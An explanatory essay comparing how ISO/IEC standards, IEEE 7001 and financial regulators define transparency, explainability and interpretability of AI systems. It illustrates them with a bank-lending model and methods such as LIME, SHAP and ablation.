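# What transparency, explainability and interpretability mean in AI standards and in machine-learning research

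## Why do these three words cause trouble?

Laws, technical standards and research papers use the words transparency, explainability and interpretability to describe knowing about or understanding an AI system, but the words have no settled meanings. In documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), transparency means roughly that the right people receive the right information about a system. In much machine-learning research, a transparent model is one that a person can understand from the model itself. When a bank says that the model behind its lending decisions is explainable, listeners can likewise take this to promise quite different things.

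An applicant whom the bank has turned down will expect a reason, preferably one they can act on. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, gives an example: the bank refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and would have offered it if they had earned £45,000. That answer doesn't cover other customers or how the model works, but the applicant may not care.

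An auditor would find it close to useless. Auditors check a model for the bank or its supervisor, so they need to know how it behaves across all applications, and will ask for documents that set out its assumptions, its logic and the conditions under which it fails. A regulator also worries about whether the model discriminates unlawfully, whether it underprices risk, and whether anybody at the bank understands it well enough to answer for it. Unlike the others, a researcher may ask whether a person can follow the computation inside the model, or whether the bank has merely run a separate tool that produces reasons afterwards.

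Official definitions do little to settle what explainability means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition in finance, and the ones they collected differ in who the explanation is for. A group of US regulatory agencies defines it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says the people affected should get easy-to-understand information about how the system reached its result. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, while one US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asks whether bank personnel reasonably understand them. A bank with good statisticians could meet the US regulator's test even if its customers didn't understand the model at all.

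Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also observe that policy discussions mostly use "explainability" where academic papers mostly use "interpretability". They propose using explainability for why a model produced an output and interpretability for how its inner workings arrived there. The proposal is sensible but not settled, since the US standards institute NIST uses explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on who is asking and for what purpose.

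### Models and black boxes

The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a model broadly, as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system, a process or data, among other things. We can picture a lending model as a formula that takes in facts from an application and returns a score. Engineers choose the form of the formula, and training sets the numbers inside it, called its *parameters*. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the records of past loans. The parameters of the trained model then normally stay the same until somebody trains it again.

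A very simple lending model might be

score = *b* + *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debt

with three parameters, of which *w*₁ and *w*₂ are called *weights*. Anyone can read this model. An extra thousand pounds of income always adds the same amount to the score, whatever the applicant owes.

A neural network chains many small formulas in layers. Each formula, called a unit, takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the result on. The result for a particular input is the unit's *activation*. The network uses the same weights for every applicant, but the activations vary.

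The non-linear rule is where reading gets harder. Suppose that one unit computes

activation = max(0, income − 2 × debt − 10)

with all sums in thousands of pounds. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 the activation is 10, and another thousand pounds of income raises it to 11. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 15, the sum inside the brackets is −10, so the activation is 0, and another thousand pounds of income changes nothing. "How much does income count?" has already stopped having a single answer, and this is one unit.

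A network that takes in 20 facts about an applicant and has two layers of 100 units each before its output has 12,301 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. By contrast, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can hold only about seven rules or nodes in mind at once. They add that advanced networks often have more parameters than training data points, and that large language models can give different answers to the same question because they choose each next word partly at random.

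This is why people call a neural network a *black box*, though the phrase misleadingly suggests secrecy. An engineer at the bank can print out every weight and activation, but has no account that connects those numbers to reasons a person would recognise.

Sometimes, though, users cannot see inside a model at all. A bank that licenses its model from a supplier, for example, may be able only to send in applications and receive scores. ISO and IEC's technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, has separate terms for systems that users cannot see inside and systems that they cannot understand. The free preview of the published text ends before these terms, but in the March 2025 draft ISO/IEC (2025) call a system a *closed box* if a user can obtain only its outputs programmatically. They call it an *opaque box* if it lacks "intrinsic interpretability", meaning that it does not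 hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. According to a note in the draft, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. The draft lists "black box" as a synonym for both terms.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A bank might rent a model that is a short decision tree, a series of if-then questions that any loan officer could follow, but be unable to see those questions because the supplier keeps them secret. Disclosure would solve that problem completely. It does much less for a large neural network, which is still opaque even when its developer has published all its weights. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the same point about language models with public weights, whose future behaviour and limits remain hard to assess.

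Many financial firms face both problems at once. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, because the models came from third parties. US supervisors accepted in their guidance that banks may have to rely more on testing how a supplier's model responds to changed inputs and on comparing it with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was stricter and considered a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm did not fully understand it.

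When nobody can read the model, people usually rely on a *post-hoc explanation*, which the draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines as an explanation that someone builds by analysing the model after its training or development. The answer about the £45,000 income is an example. To find it, an analyst or a program looks for the smallest change to the application that would turn the refusal into an offer. Another common method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, and fits a much simpler model that imitates the original for applications close to this one. The analyst then takes the reasons from the simpler model. A third method, SHAP, divides a single output among the facts that went into it, so that an insurer could tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on a premium and vehicle type for 30%.

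None of these methods requires anyone to understand the network, which makes them attractive but also causes their problems. LIME's explanation strictly describes the imitation, and it describes the network only as far as the imitation is good. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the known weaknesses: an explanation may not match the model's actual decision, it can change drastically when the data change slightly, and a misleading one can look plausible. There is also no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

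So the bank's sentence can be true and still mislead. If "explainable" means that the bank can give each refused applicant a usable reason, a neural network with one of these tools attached may well qualify. A researcher who took the word to mean that people can understand the model itself would call the same system a black box.

### Who defines the words, and with what force

In the introduction to the published TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) concede that the field "is suffering from a certain terminological inconsistency". They attribute this to the number of communities involved, which discuss the same methods under the names "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency". They therefore use "explainability" as the umbrella term and list methods that can help with regulatory requirements "labelled one way or another".

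This is a reasonable answer for an engineer looking for a method, but it is less helpful to someone who has to work out what a particular law or bank meant by the word. The ISO and IEC specification does, however, usefully tie explainability to "a given human audience", and it treats the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people subject to a system's decisions under separate headings. Under that definition, the claim "our model is explainable" is incomplete because it leaves out the audience.

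Even the document's title has changed. In October 2020, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for artificial intelligence, agreed to put the project to a ballot as "Objectives and methods for explainability of ML models and AI systems" (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). By the time the document was published in September 2025, its title also included "interpretability".

SC 42 dates from 2017 and has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute. National standards bodies take part through their membership of ISO or IEC. The IEEE Standards Association, the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also publishes documents on AI, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems. ISO lists the IEEE as an organisation in liaison with SC 42, but the liaison does not oblige either side to adopt the other's vocabulary.

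In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, does this work. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, it adopts international standards from committees such as SC 42 and writes European ones to support EU legislation. Writing the European standards has gone slowly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

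These committees' publications differ in standing. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology document, is an International Standard, which ISO describes as its core product. TS 6254 is a Technical Specification, a form ISO uses for work still under technical development or when immediate agreement on an International Standard is not possible. ISO publishes Technical Specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, and they may later become International Standards. *About ISO Documents*, a guide by ISO's committee for intelligent transport systems (ISO/TC 204), gives the review period as three years for a Technical Specification and five for an International Standard. In Germany's national catalogue, DIN's entry for *ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025) labels it a *Vornorm*, or pre-standard. The vocabulary of TS 6254 is therefore best read as the committee's current position, which could change at the next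 review.

Not everyone can easily look up this position, either. ISO's catalogue lists the specification at 204 Swiss francs (ISO/IEC, 2025). An applicant who wanted to know what the bank meant by "explainable in the sense of TS 6254" would have to buy the document or rely on the preview and an old draft.

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary. A company has to follow one when someone with power over the company attaches consequences to ignoring it. The simplest way is through a contract. For example, a bank can require the supplier of its scoring model to follow a named standard as a condition of purchase. A supplier that then ignores the standard breaks the contract, even though no law required the supplier to follow it.

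A law can do something similar. Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that put the law's requirements into technical terms. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, once a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the legal provisions and, if it does, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show for itself that it meets the requirements.

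According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the EU's Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. The way these standards are developed has drawn criticism, which uses "transparency" in another sense. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the word refers to the openness of the standard-writing process, not to any model.

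TS 6254 gives no presumption of conformity, since only European standards cited in the Official Journal can do that. JTC 21 is also preparing a guide to its standards for the AI Act, with an overview of key terms and definitions. DIN's project page for the guide, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, describes it as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity, so a developer would gain no legal protection by copying its definition of transparency word for word.

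## How do ISO/IEC standards define the terms?

ISO and IEC define the terms in four documents, all from the committee SC 42. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is the general terminology standard. TS 6254 (September 2025) covers explainability and interpretability, and ISO/IEC 12792 (November 2025) covers transparency. TR 24028 (2020), a Technical Report on trustworthiness, discusses transparency and explainability at some length. The documents overlap a good deal and do not always agree.

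iTeh Standards, a distributor of ISO documents, shows a longer sample of the published TS 6254 than the official preview, and in it ISO/IEC (2025) give all thirty definitions. The wording is almost the same as in the March 2025 draft, so anyone who worked from the draft has little to correct.

### Transparency as information

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a system as transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European edition of the transparency standard, repeats this wording.

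A "stakeholder" here is any person, group or organisation that can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected. The applicant whom the bank refused is therefore a stakeholder. The definition does not specify whether the applicant is a *relevant* stakeholder or which information is *appropriate* for them, and in practice the bank will often decide.

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared ISO/IEC 22989 with six other standards, guidelines and laws, using a fixed list of criteria. At least two of them read each document, and a larger group settled disagreements. Nearly all the documents explicitly named non-users affected by a system as an audience for transparency. ISO/IEC 22989 did not, so a bank could follow it and still tell its applicants very little. The standard also had no requirement to tell users that they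 are dealing with AI.

A note in TS 6254 says the information can include a system's features, performance, limitations, design choices, assumptions and data sources. Another note warns that disclosing the wrong information can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. Providing this information doesn't require anyone to understand the model. If the bank gives its auditor a complete file on the neural network's training data, test results and known failures, the system is plausibly transparent to the auditor in the ISO/IEC sense, although a researcher would still call the network a black box.

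ISO/IEC made one change when they copied the definition into TS 6254. The information must now be "communicated" rather than "made available". The difference could matter in a dispute if, for example, a bank posted a report on a web page that no applicant opened. The report would be available, but the bank would struggle to argue that it had communicated the contents. The March 2025 draft already used the new verb but cited 22989 as if the wording were the same. The published edition notes the change.

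ISO/IEC 12792, published two months later, uses "made available" in its main text, but its introduction describes transparency as stakeholders *receiving* relevant information. A contract that refers to "the ISO definition of transparency" should therefore quote the sentence it relies on.

According to the AI Standards Hub, participants at a workshop held to inform ISO/IEC's work proposed much stricter wording, calling for "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". They also discussed "truthful" as an alternative to "faithful". The published definition of a transparent system uses none of these adjectives and describes the information only as "appropriate".

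An organisation can also be transparent, which CEN-CENELEC describe in terms of how "appropriate activities and decisions are communicated to relevant stakeholders". A bank that publicly explains how its board approved the lending model is transparent in this sense, regardless of what it discloses about the model itself. The standard cites clause 10.3.1 of TR 24028 as the source of this idea, but that report's contents list shows no such clause, and its chapter 10 is the conclusion.

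TR 24028 itself has a more demanding idea of system transparency. In the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 24028 : 2020* (2022), transparency involves opening data, features, models, algorithms, training methods and quality assurance to external inspection, rather than only describing them. The report also says that inspection alone may not help everyone. A trained expert might need only a short summary of the model and its variables, but a layperson would first need an introductory course in AI.

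### Explainability: from factors to reasons

The technology trade association ITI (2022) repeats the definition of explainability from ISO/IEC 22989. Under that definition, an explainable system can "express important factors influencing the AI system results" in terms that people understand. The aim is to explain why the system made a decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one.

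TS 6254 instead defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This wording no longer requires the system to express anything. A note adds that explainability methods can also enable people to form their own interpretations. A short decision tree for loan applications, for example, fits this definition better than the old one. The tree expresses nothing about any particular refusal, but a loan officer can follow its questions and see why the bank refused someone.

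Under the new definition, whether an explanation succeeds also depends on the audience. Suppose a bank uses a tool that reports that income accounted for 40% of the influence on a score and debt for 30%. The bank has expressed important factors in arguably understandable words, but an applicant may read the figures and still not know why the bank refused the loan. To support a claim under TS 6254, the bank would need some evidence of what applicants comprehend. For example, it could ask some applicants to predict what the model would do with a changed application.

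TS 6254 is looser in another respect. The earlier definition refers to important factors influencing a result, which covers only factors that did influence it. TS 6254 refers instead to "reasons", meaning either rationales or justifications, and a justification as ISO/IEC define it need not have influenced the result.

The relationship between explainability and transparency has also changed. In TR 24028, explainability is an important component of a transparent system but does not guarantee transparency. In TS 6254, the concept of explainability includes some analysis and visualisation methods but excludes transparency and AI literacy.

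ISO/IEC (2022) include sections on explainability and transparency in 22989 but none on interpretability, which the standard appears not to define. TS 6254 has "interpretability" in its title, but the only related terms among its thirty definitions are "intrinsic interpretability" and "interpretation". ISO/IEC remark that "some circles" use interpretability for what they call explainability, and that TS 6254 does not make this kind of distinction. The treatment of interpretability in 22989 could change, since the British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the standard as current but under review.

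### From a decision to an explanation

In TS 6254, what counts as a reason depends on a chain of definitions that leads back to the decision somebody wants explained. The table shows how the earlier terms in the chain apply to the bank.

| Term | Meaning in TS 6254, in brief | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An option that the system considers | Offer a loan, or refuse it |
| Decision | What the system produces to fulfil its task | Refuse this application |
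| Decision process | The steps and criteria by which the system analyses an input and chooses an outcome | The whole computation from application to refusal |
| Behaviour | Any observable effect of the decision process | This refusal, or a high refusal rate in one district |
| Factor | Something that the process considers and that can affect the decision | Income |
| Cause | Any circumstance that can lead to the decision | An income of £30,000, or the way the network combines income with debt |

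"Behaviour" includes statistical properties of all the system's decisions, even future ones. An auditor who asks why the bank refuses so many people in one district is therefore asking about behaviour, and so is an applicant who asks about one refusal.

A *rationale* is information, or an analysis of it, on which the system bases its decisions. A rationale for a single decision identifies at least one cause that affected the decision process. A *justification* is information "sufficient to choose a given decision" among the possible outcomes. According to a note, a justification identifies relevant causes "without assumption" about which causes affected the process.

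An *explanation* is then the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that humans can understand. An *interpretation* is the result of a human understanding a rationale or justification. The loan officer who reads the decision tree forms an interpretation, even though nobody has written an explanation. The bank's refusal letter contains an explanation, and the applicant who understands it forms an interpretation.

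### When the stated reason played no part

The "or" between rationale and justification allows an explanation to give a reason that the system didn't use. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone from certain postcodes, accepts everyone else and ignores income. People in those postcodes tend to earn less. An analyst who sees only the applications and decisions infers the rule "the bank refuses people who earn under £35,000", and the bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that they earn too little.

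Low income is information that a lender could choose to base a refusal on, so it seems to qualify as a justification. The bank has stated it in plain words that the applicant understands. On a natural reading of ISO/IEC's definitions, the applicant has received an explanation, even though only the postcode affected the decision. If they find a better-paid job and apply again from the same address, the network will refuse them again.

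The definition doesn't specify whether the information must be sufficient under the model's own criteria or under those of a sensible lender. Under the model's criteria, low income arguably isn't "sufficient" for a refusal, since this network would approve a loan for a person with the same income in another postcode. However, that reading fits poorly with the note, which expressly sets aside the question of what affected the decision process.

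TS 6254 uses the term *behavioural accuracy* for how well an explanation matches what the system does. It defines this as the "adequacy" between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the system's actual decisions. The definition contains no formula, but the share of matching decisions is an obvious measure. Suppose the network refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the income rule would refuse 310, including 280 of those 300. The rule wrongly predicts 30 refusals and misses 20, so it agrees with the network in 950 of the 1,000 cases, or 95%.

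The rule gets a high score even though it is based on income, which the network ignores. The analyst could expose the problem by raising the applicant's income in a test application and leaving everything else the same. The network would still refuse the application, but changing only the postcode would lead to an offer. Tests like these can reveal a false reason without anyone reading the weights, but they are much harder when a model uses hundreds of facts that interact.

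*Simulatability* is a separate quality. It is people's ability to use the information provided to apply the criteria in their heads and obtain the output. The income rule is very simulatable, but a complete printout of the network's weights is not, even though anyone who did the arithmetic would match every decision.

The thirty defined terms do not include "faithfulness", which would be the natural word for how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the output. In the chapter on stakeholders, however, ISO/IEC observe that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension and control over "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". They argue that several paths often lead from input to output, and an explanation can focus on those that the user can act on.

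This is reasonable when the reason given is one of the actual causes of the decision. If age and income both counted against an applicant, it's more useful to tell them about income. TS 6254 also uses the word "explanation" for the postcode example, where the bank gives a cause that played no part in the decision.

Justifications should arguably still count as explanations. In one ISO/IEC scenario, a doctor may overrule an automated diagnosis because it is atypical. If the system points to findings in the patient's scan that support the diagnosis, the doctor can check them against their own knowledge. The findings are useful even if the system relied on something else, because the doctor mainly needs to know whether the diagnosis is right.

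A justification does not help an auditor who is looking for discrimination. ISO/IEC list "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" and identifying the causes of an incorrect decision among the purposes of explainability, and only a rationale can serve those two. A justification can strengthen confidence in the system, which is also on the list, but it may strengthen it too much. The drafters were aware of this danger, and the March 2025 draft has an annex with sections on confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A bank that calls its model explainable under TS 6254 should therefore also specify whether it supplies rationales or only justifications.

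TR 24028 had instead distinguished three kinds of explanation. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a *causal* explanation covers how the system arrived at a result, an *epistemic* one covers why the result is true of the world, and a *justificatory* one covers why the decision is fair and valid. The report gives the example of a credit decision in which an applicant's gender weighed heavily. Knowing this gives part of the causal explanation, but an epistemic explanation would have to show what gender has to do with creditworthiness, and a justificatory one would have to show by what standard a lender could defend using it.

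The terms "justificatory explanation" and "justification" are easy to confuse. In the older TR 24028, a justificatory explanation has to refer to regulations, standards and other social facts, but in TS 6254 a justification can be a single fact about the applicant. In TR 24028, a full explanation can also combine causal, epistemic and justificatory parts, whereas under TS 6254 a justification is enough for an explanation.

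### Closed boxes and opaque boxes

The published TS 6254 keeps the draft's distinction between a *closed box*, which users cannot see inside, and an *opaque box*, which lacks *intrinsic interpretability*. The draft labels the closed-box entry "access" and the opaque-box entry "explainability". An intrinsically interpretable model must hold its criteria and steps "in an intelligible way in its structure or content".

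A model can be open to its supplier but closed to the bank that rents it. Opacity, as the term is used here, is a property of the model and does not depend on who has access, so a large neural network is opaque to both the supplier and the bank.

The note that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible is only an illustration. The small lending network has 12,301 parameters, far fewer than a million, and nobody could read its decision process either. A table that lists an interest rate for each of two million postcodes has two million parameters, yet anyone can look up the line they need, so the note is right to say "usually".

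The ISO/IEC definitions do not specify who must be able to understand an intrinsically interpretable model. The definition of explainability refers to a given audience, but the definition of intrinsic interpretability does not, and an engineer may understand a structure that a loan officer does not. It is also unclear whether a network would stop being opaque if researchers spent months working out what its parts do. The phrase "in its structure or content" suggests that people should be able to understand the model as it stands, but it does not rule out that this could take them a lot of work.

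An opaque box model can still be explainable. According to a note in TS 6254, people often use post-hoc explanations with such models. Explainability is a property of the whole system in relation to an audience, whereas intrinsic interpretability is a property of the model.

### How far the methods reach into a network

TS 6254 groups its methods into empirical analysis, post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, architecture- and task-driven methods, and data explanation. These groups differ greatly in how much they can reveal about a neural network's own computation.

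Empirical analysis mostly means studying results. An error analysis could show that the lending network misjudges self-employed applicants without showing how it does so. *Ablation*, which ISO/IEC also place in this group, can go beyond results. In machine learning, it means removing part of a system, such as an input, a whole component or a single unit, and measuring what changes.

The unit in the earlier example computes max(0, income − 2 × debt − 10), in thousands of pounds, and in this case the network adds three times the result to the score. An engineer sets the unit's activation to zero and reruns the applications. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, the activation was 10, so the score falls by 30 points. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 15, the activation was already 0, so the score doesn't change. The engineer now knows that the unit matters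 for some applicants, but not that it compares income with twice the debt. In a large network, the engineer could even wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't matter, because other units may do much the same job and hide the effect of removing it.

ISO/IEC divide post-hoc methods into *local* ones, which explain a single prediction, and *global* ones, which explain how the model typically operates. LIME and SHAP can work from inputs and outputs alone, without examining the network's internals, so they are suitable for closed-box models. Other post-hoc methods use the network's weights to calculate how strongly the output reacts to each input. Even these methods usually show only how much each input mattered, for example that income on an application form mattered a lot and age a little, and not how the network used those inputs to compute the output.

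"Legible models", one of the inherently interpretable components, avoid the problem. If the bank scores applicants with a simple formula of income and debt, the formula is the decision process, and a person who reads it knows the rationale. But this only works if the bank uses the formula instead of the network. If it trains a legible model to imitate the network, the problem returns, because the imitation may be inaccurate.

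Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the system's design. With multi-step processing, a bank could have one model estimate an applicant's spare income and another use that estimate to make a decision. A loan officer could check the estimate, though each model might still be opaque. Another listed method is "rationale generation as auxiliary output", where the system produces a reason alongside its decision. That reason may be only a justification in TS 6254's sense, a problem that is especially pressing for language models.

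The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 24028 describes explanations of what each layer of a network contributes to an output, and more detailed ones that inspect the role of each neuron, or unit. TS 6254 has no separate heading for such work, though it could fall under global post-hoc methods. Someone who picks a method from TS 6254's headings could satisfy many audiences without learning what happens between the network's input and its output.

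### A list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 lists the information that people might need about a system, in what ISO/IEC (2025) call a taxonomy of "information elements". It does not cover explanation methods. CEN-CENELEC adopted the text without changes, and national standards bodies had until May 2026 to do the same and withdraw any conflicting standards. As a result, its vocabulary has stronger formal standing in Europe than that of TS 6254.

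The list has four levels:

- **Context:** effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumer needs.
- **System:** intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, risk management, access to internal elements, and performance.
- **Model:** the type of technology, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, the data used and the computational cost.
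- **Dataset:** where the data came from, what they contain, their biases, and how people prepared them.

The levels are modular, so if the bank builds its lending system on another company's general-purpose model, it can refer to that company's documentation for the model and write its own for the lending system. It may leave out the supplier's recommended uses if they are unrelated to lending.

The bank does not have to disclose everything. CEN-CENELEC's examples of legitimate omissions include proprietary source code, the funders of a dataset when a contract forbids naming them, and the pay of data labellers when disclosure would harm their privacy. An organisation may also weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each item. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers any organisation and any AI system, but we learn little from the bank's claim to follow ISO/IEC 12792 until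 we see which items it filled in.

The model level is supposed to cover the "internal functioning of the system", which sounds close to what researchers mean by transparency. But much of it consists of what engineers chose or measured, such as the *hyperparameters*, the settings they fix before training. The bank could document its network's layers, training procedure and test results in full, and give an auditor access to every weight, even if nobody at the bank knew what any unit in the network does.

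## How do IEEE, NIST and other documents differ from ISO/IEC?

The IEEE's main document on the subject is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. The IEEE approved it in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and lets anyone read it for free (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, and his colleagues explained the thinking behind the draft in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021), a few months before its approval.

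The standard covers more than robots. The draft counts any system as autonomous if it can make decisions itself in response to some input, with varying degrees of human involvement. The drafters list loan recommendation systems among their examples, so the standard covers the bank's lending model.

### Honest information about causes

The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be "honest", "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

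The ISO/IEC definition requires only "appropriate" information. It does not explicitly require the information to be true, though one could argue that false information is never appropriate. It also does not require the information to be about causes.

When the network decides by postcode but the bank blames low income, the bank's reason seems to count as an explanation under TS 6254. It does not provide transparency under the IEEE definition, because income did not cause the decision. The bank's analyst sincerely believed the income rule, but that doesn't change the result, because according to Winfield and colleagues, "honest" excludes false information as well as deceptive information.

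*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which adopts a similar definition, warns that a developer can hide bad intentions behind too much information. It therefore requires information to be of the right amount, truthful, relevant and clear, four tests borrowed from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. The IEEE definition covers truth and relevance, and arguably clarity, but sets no explicit limit on quantity.

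The IEEE standard defines explainability as the extent to which a system's "internal state and decision-making processes" are accessible to non-experts, which makes it the part of transparency that ordinary people can use. TS 6254 treats the two as separate concepts, and its audience for an explanation can consist entirely of experts. If the bank gives its auditor a detailed technical account of the reasons for the model's output, the model may be explainable to the auditor under TS 6254. Under the IEEE definition, that account contributes to transparency but not to explainability.

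The drafters describe deep neural networks as a challenge to explainability at least, "if not necessarily to transparency in general". They leave open whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges from them. Machine-learning researchers who use "transparent" for a model that people can understand by itself would say it is not.

### Five groups and a scale from 0 to 5

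The ISO/IEC standards don't specify which stakeholders are relevant, whereas IEEE 7001 names five groups: users; the general public and bystanders; safety certification agencies; accident investigators; and lawyers or expert witnesses. The first two groups consist mostly of non-experts. Each group has its own transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level from 1 upwards is a requirement that a system either demonstrably meets or doesn't.

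For users of robots, level 1 in the drafters' abbreviated list is a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances. Level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation. Level 3 is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?". The levels are not cumulative, so a manufacturer can offer the simulation without the manual.

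The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. Level 1 requires a device that records the robot's surroundings. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements. Level 3 requires the log to follow an established standard and to include the robot's high-level decisions. Level 4 is the first to require the log to include the *reasons* for those decisions. Level 5 also requires the designers to supply tools to visualise the log.

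Winfield and colleagues use RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with an internet connection, cameras for eyes and a chatbot, to show how an assessment works. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that nobody could investigate an accident with the toy because it kept no log, so the new assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added one.

| Group | Level met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
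| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, which also covers risks such as addiction and over-trust; an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Certification agencies | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and of how the manufacturer validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and movements |
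| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can obtain |

This is a respectable result, but nothing in the table would explain to a parent or an investigator why RoboTED did any particular thing. The user levels that RoboTED meets cover its general behaviour, and its log is two levels below the one that covers reasons. The definition of transparency refers to causes, but a system can meet the lower levels by providing information from which somebody else would have to work out the causes.

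Designers can also use the scales before they build anything. In another invented case, a company planning a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals aims for level 3 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers. It decides against levels 4 and 5 for investigators, explaining in writing that the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The drafters consider such explicit justification one of the benefits of the exercise. A bank might find it harder to justify in writing why applicants need no "why" function.

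### What a claim of compliance is worth

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. This minimum is low because the groups are independent and the right level depends on the risk. The drafters think it could be adequate in some "bounded and benign" uses, but they expect safety-critical systems to need much more. They recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide how much.

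For this reason they call it "misleading" simply to say that a system is compliant, and say that the correct description lists its level for every group. The bank could comply by giving users an honest guide to how its scoring generally works, which reaches level 1 for them, and giving auditors, investigators and courts nothing. "Compliant with IEEE 7001" would be true of both that system and one that scored 4 or 5 for every group. The full list of levels would show the difference, so there seems to be little reason for a customer or regulator to accept anything shorter.

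The levels also have to be testable, and there is some evidence against them. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 people who build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 for users in one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices. One scenario was a credit-scoring system that has to explain its decisions better to loan applicants. Only four interviewees thought the level appropriate, half thought it appropriate under certain conditions, and about a third rejected it.

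Some objections were to the yes-or-no test itself. One software engineer, asked to judge whether a system provides "accessible information", replied, "Nope, can't answer that question." The wording did not specify who the users were, what they needed to know or whether they would rather read or watch. Another participant wondered how detailed an explanation would have to be for level 3. The sample was small, mostly European and recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, and the study collected designers' opinions without testing whether users benefit. But if designers can't tell whether they have reached level 1, two assessors could easily disagree about it.

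The difficulty at the top of the scale is technical. Winfield and colleagues admitted in 2021 that several of the higher levels needed techniques that were not yet ready to apply. In *AI Watch*, a 2023 study by the European Commission's research centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues found the draft valuable on record-keeping and human oversight. But they thought some of the highest levels demanded explanations that might be hard to achieve, or experimental methods not mature enough for a harmonised standard.

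Language models have since made the "why did you just do that?" function easy to build, because any chatbot will answer the question. The definition also requires the answer to be honest and relevant to the causes, and a fluent answer doesn't necessarily meet either requirement.

### From the draft to the published text

The definitions above come from the drafters' paper of July 2021. Schor and colleagues worked from a draft dated August 2021, which requires the information to be "truthful" instead of "honest". The drafters had already explained "honest" as excluding falsehood, so the change probably makes little practical difference, though "truthful" fits that explanation better.

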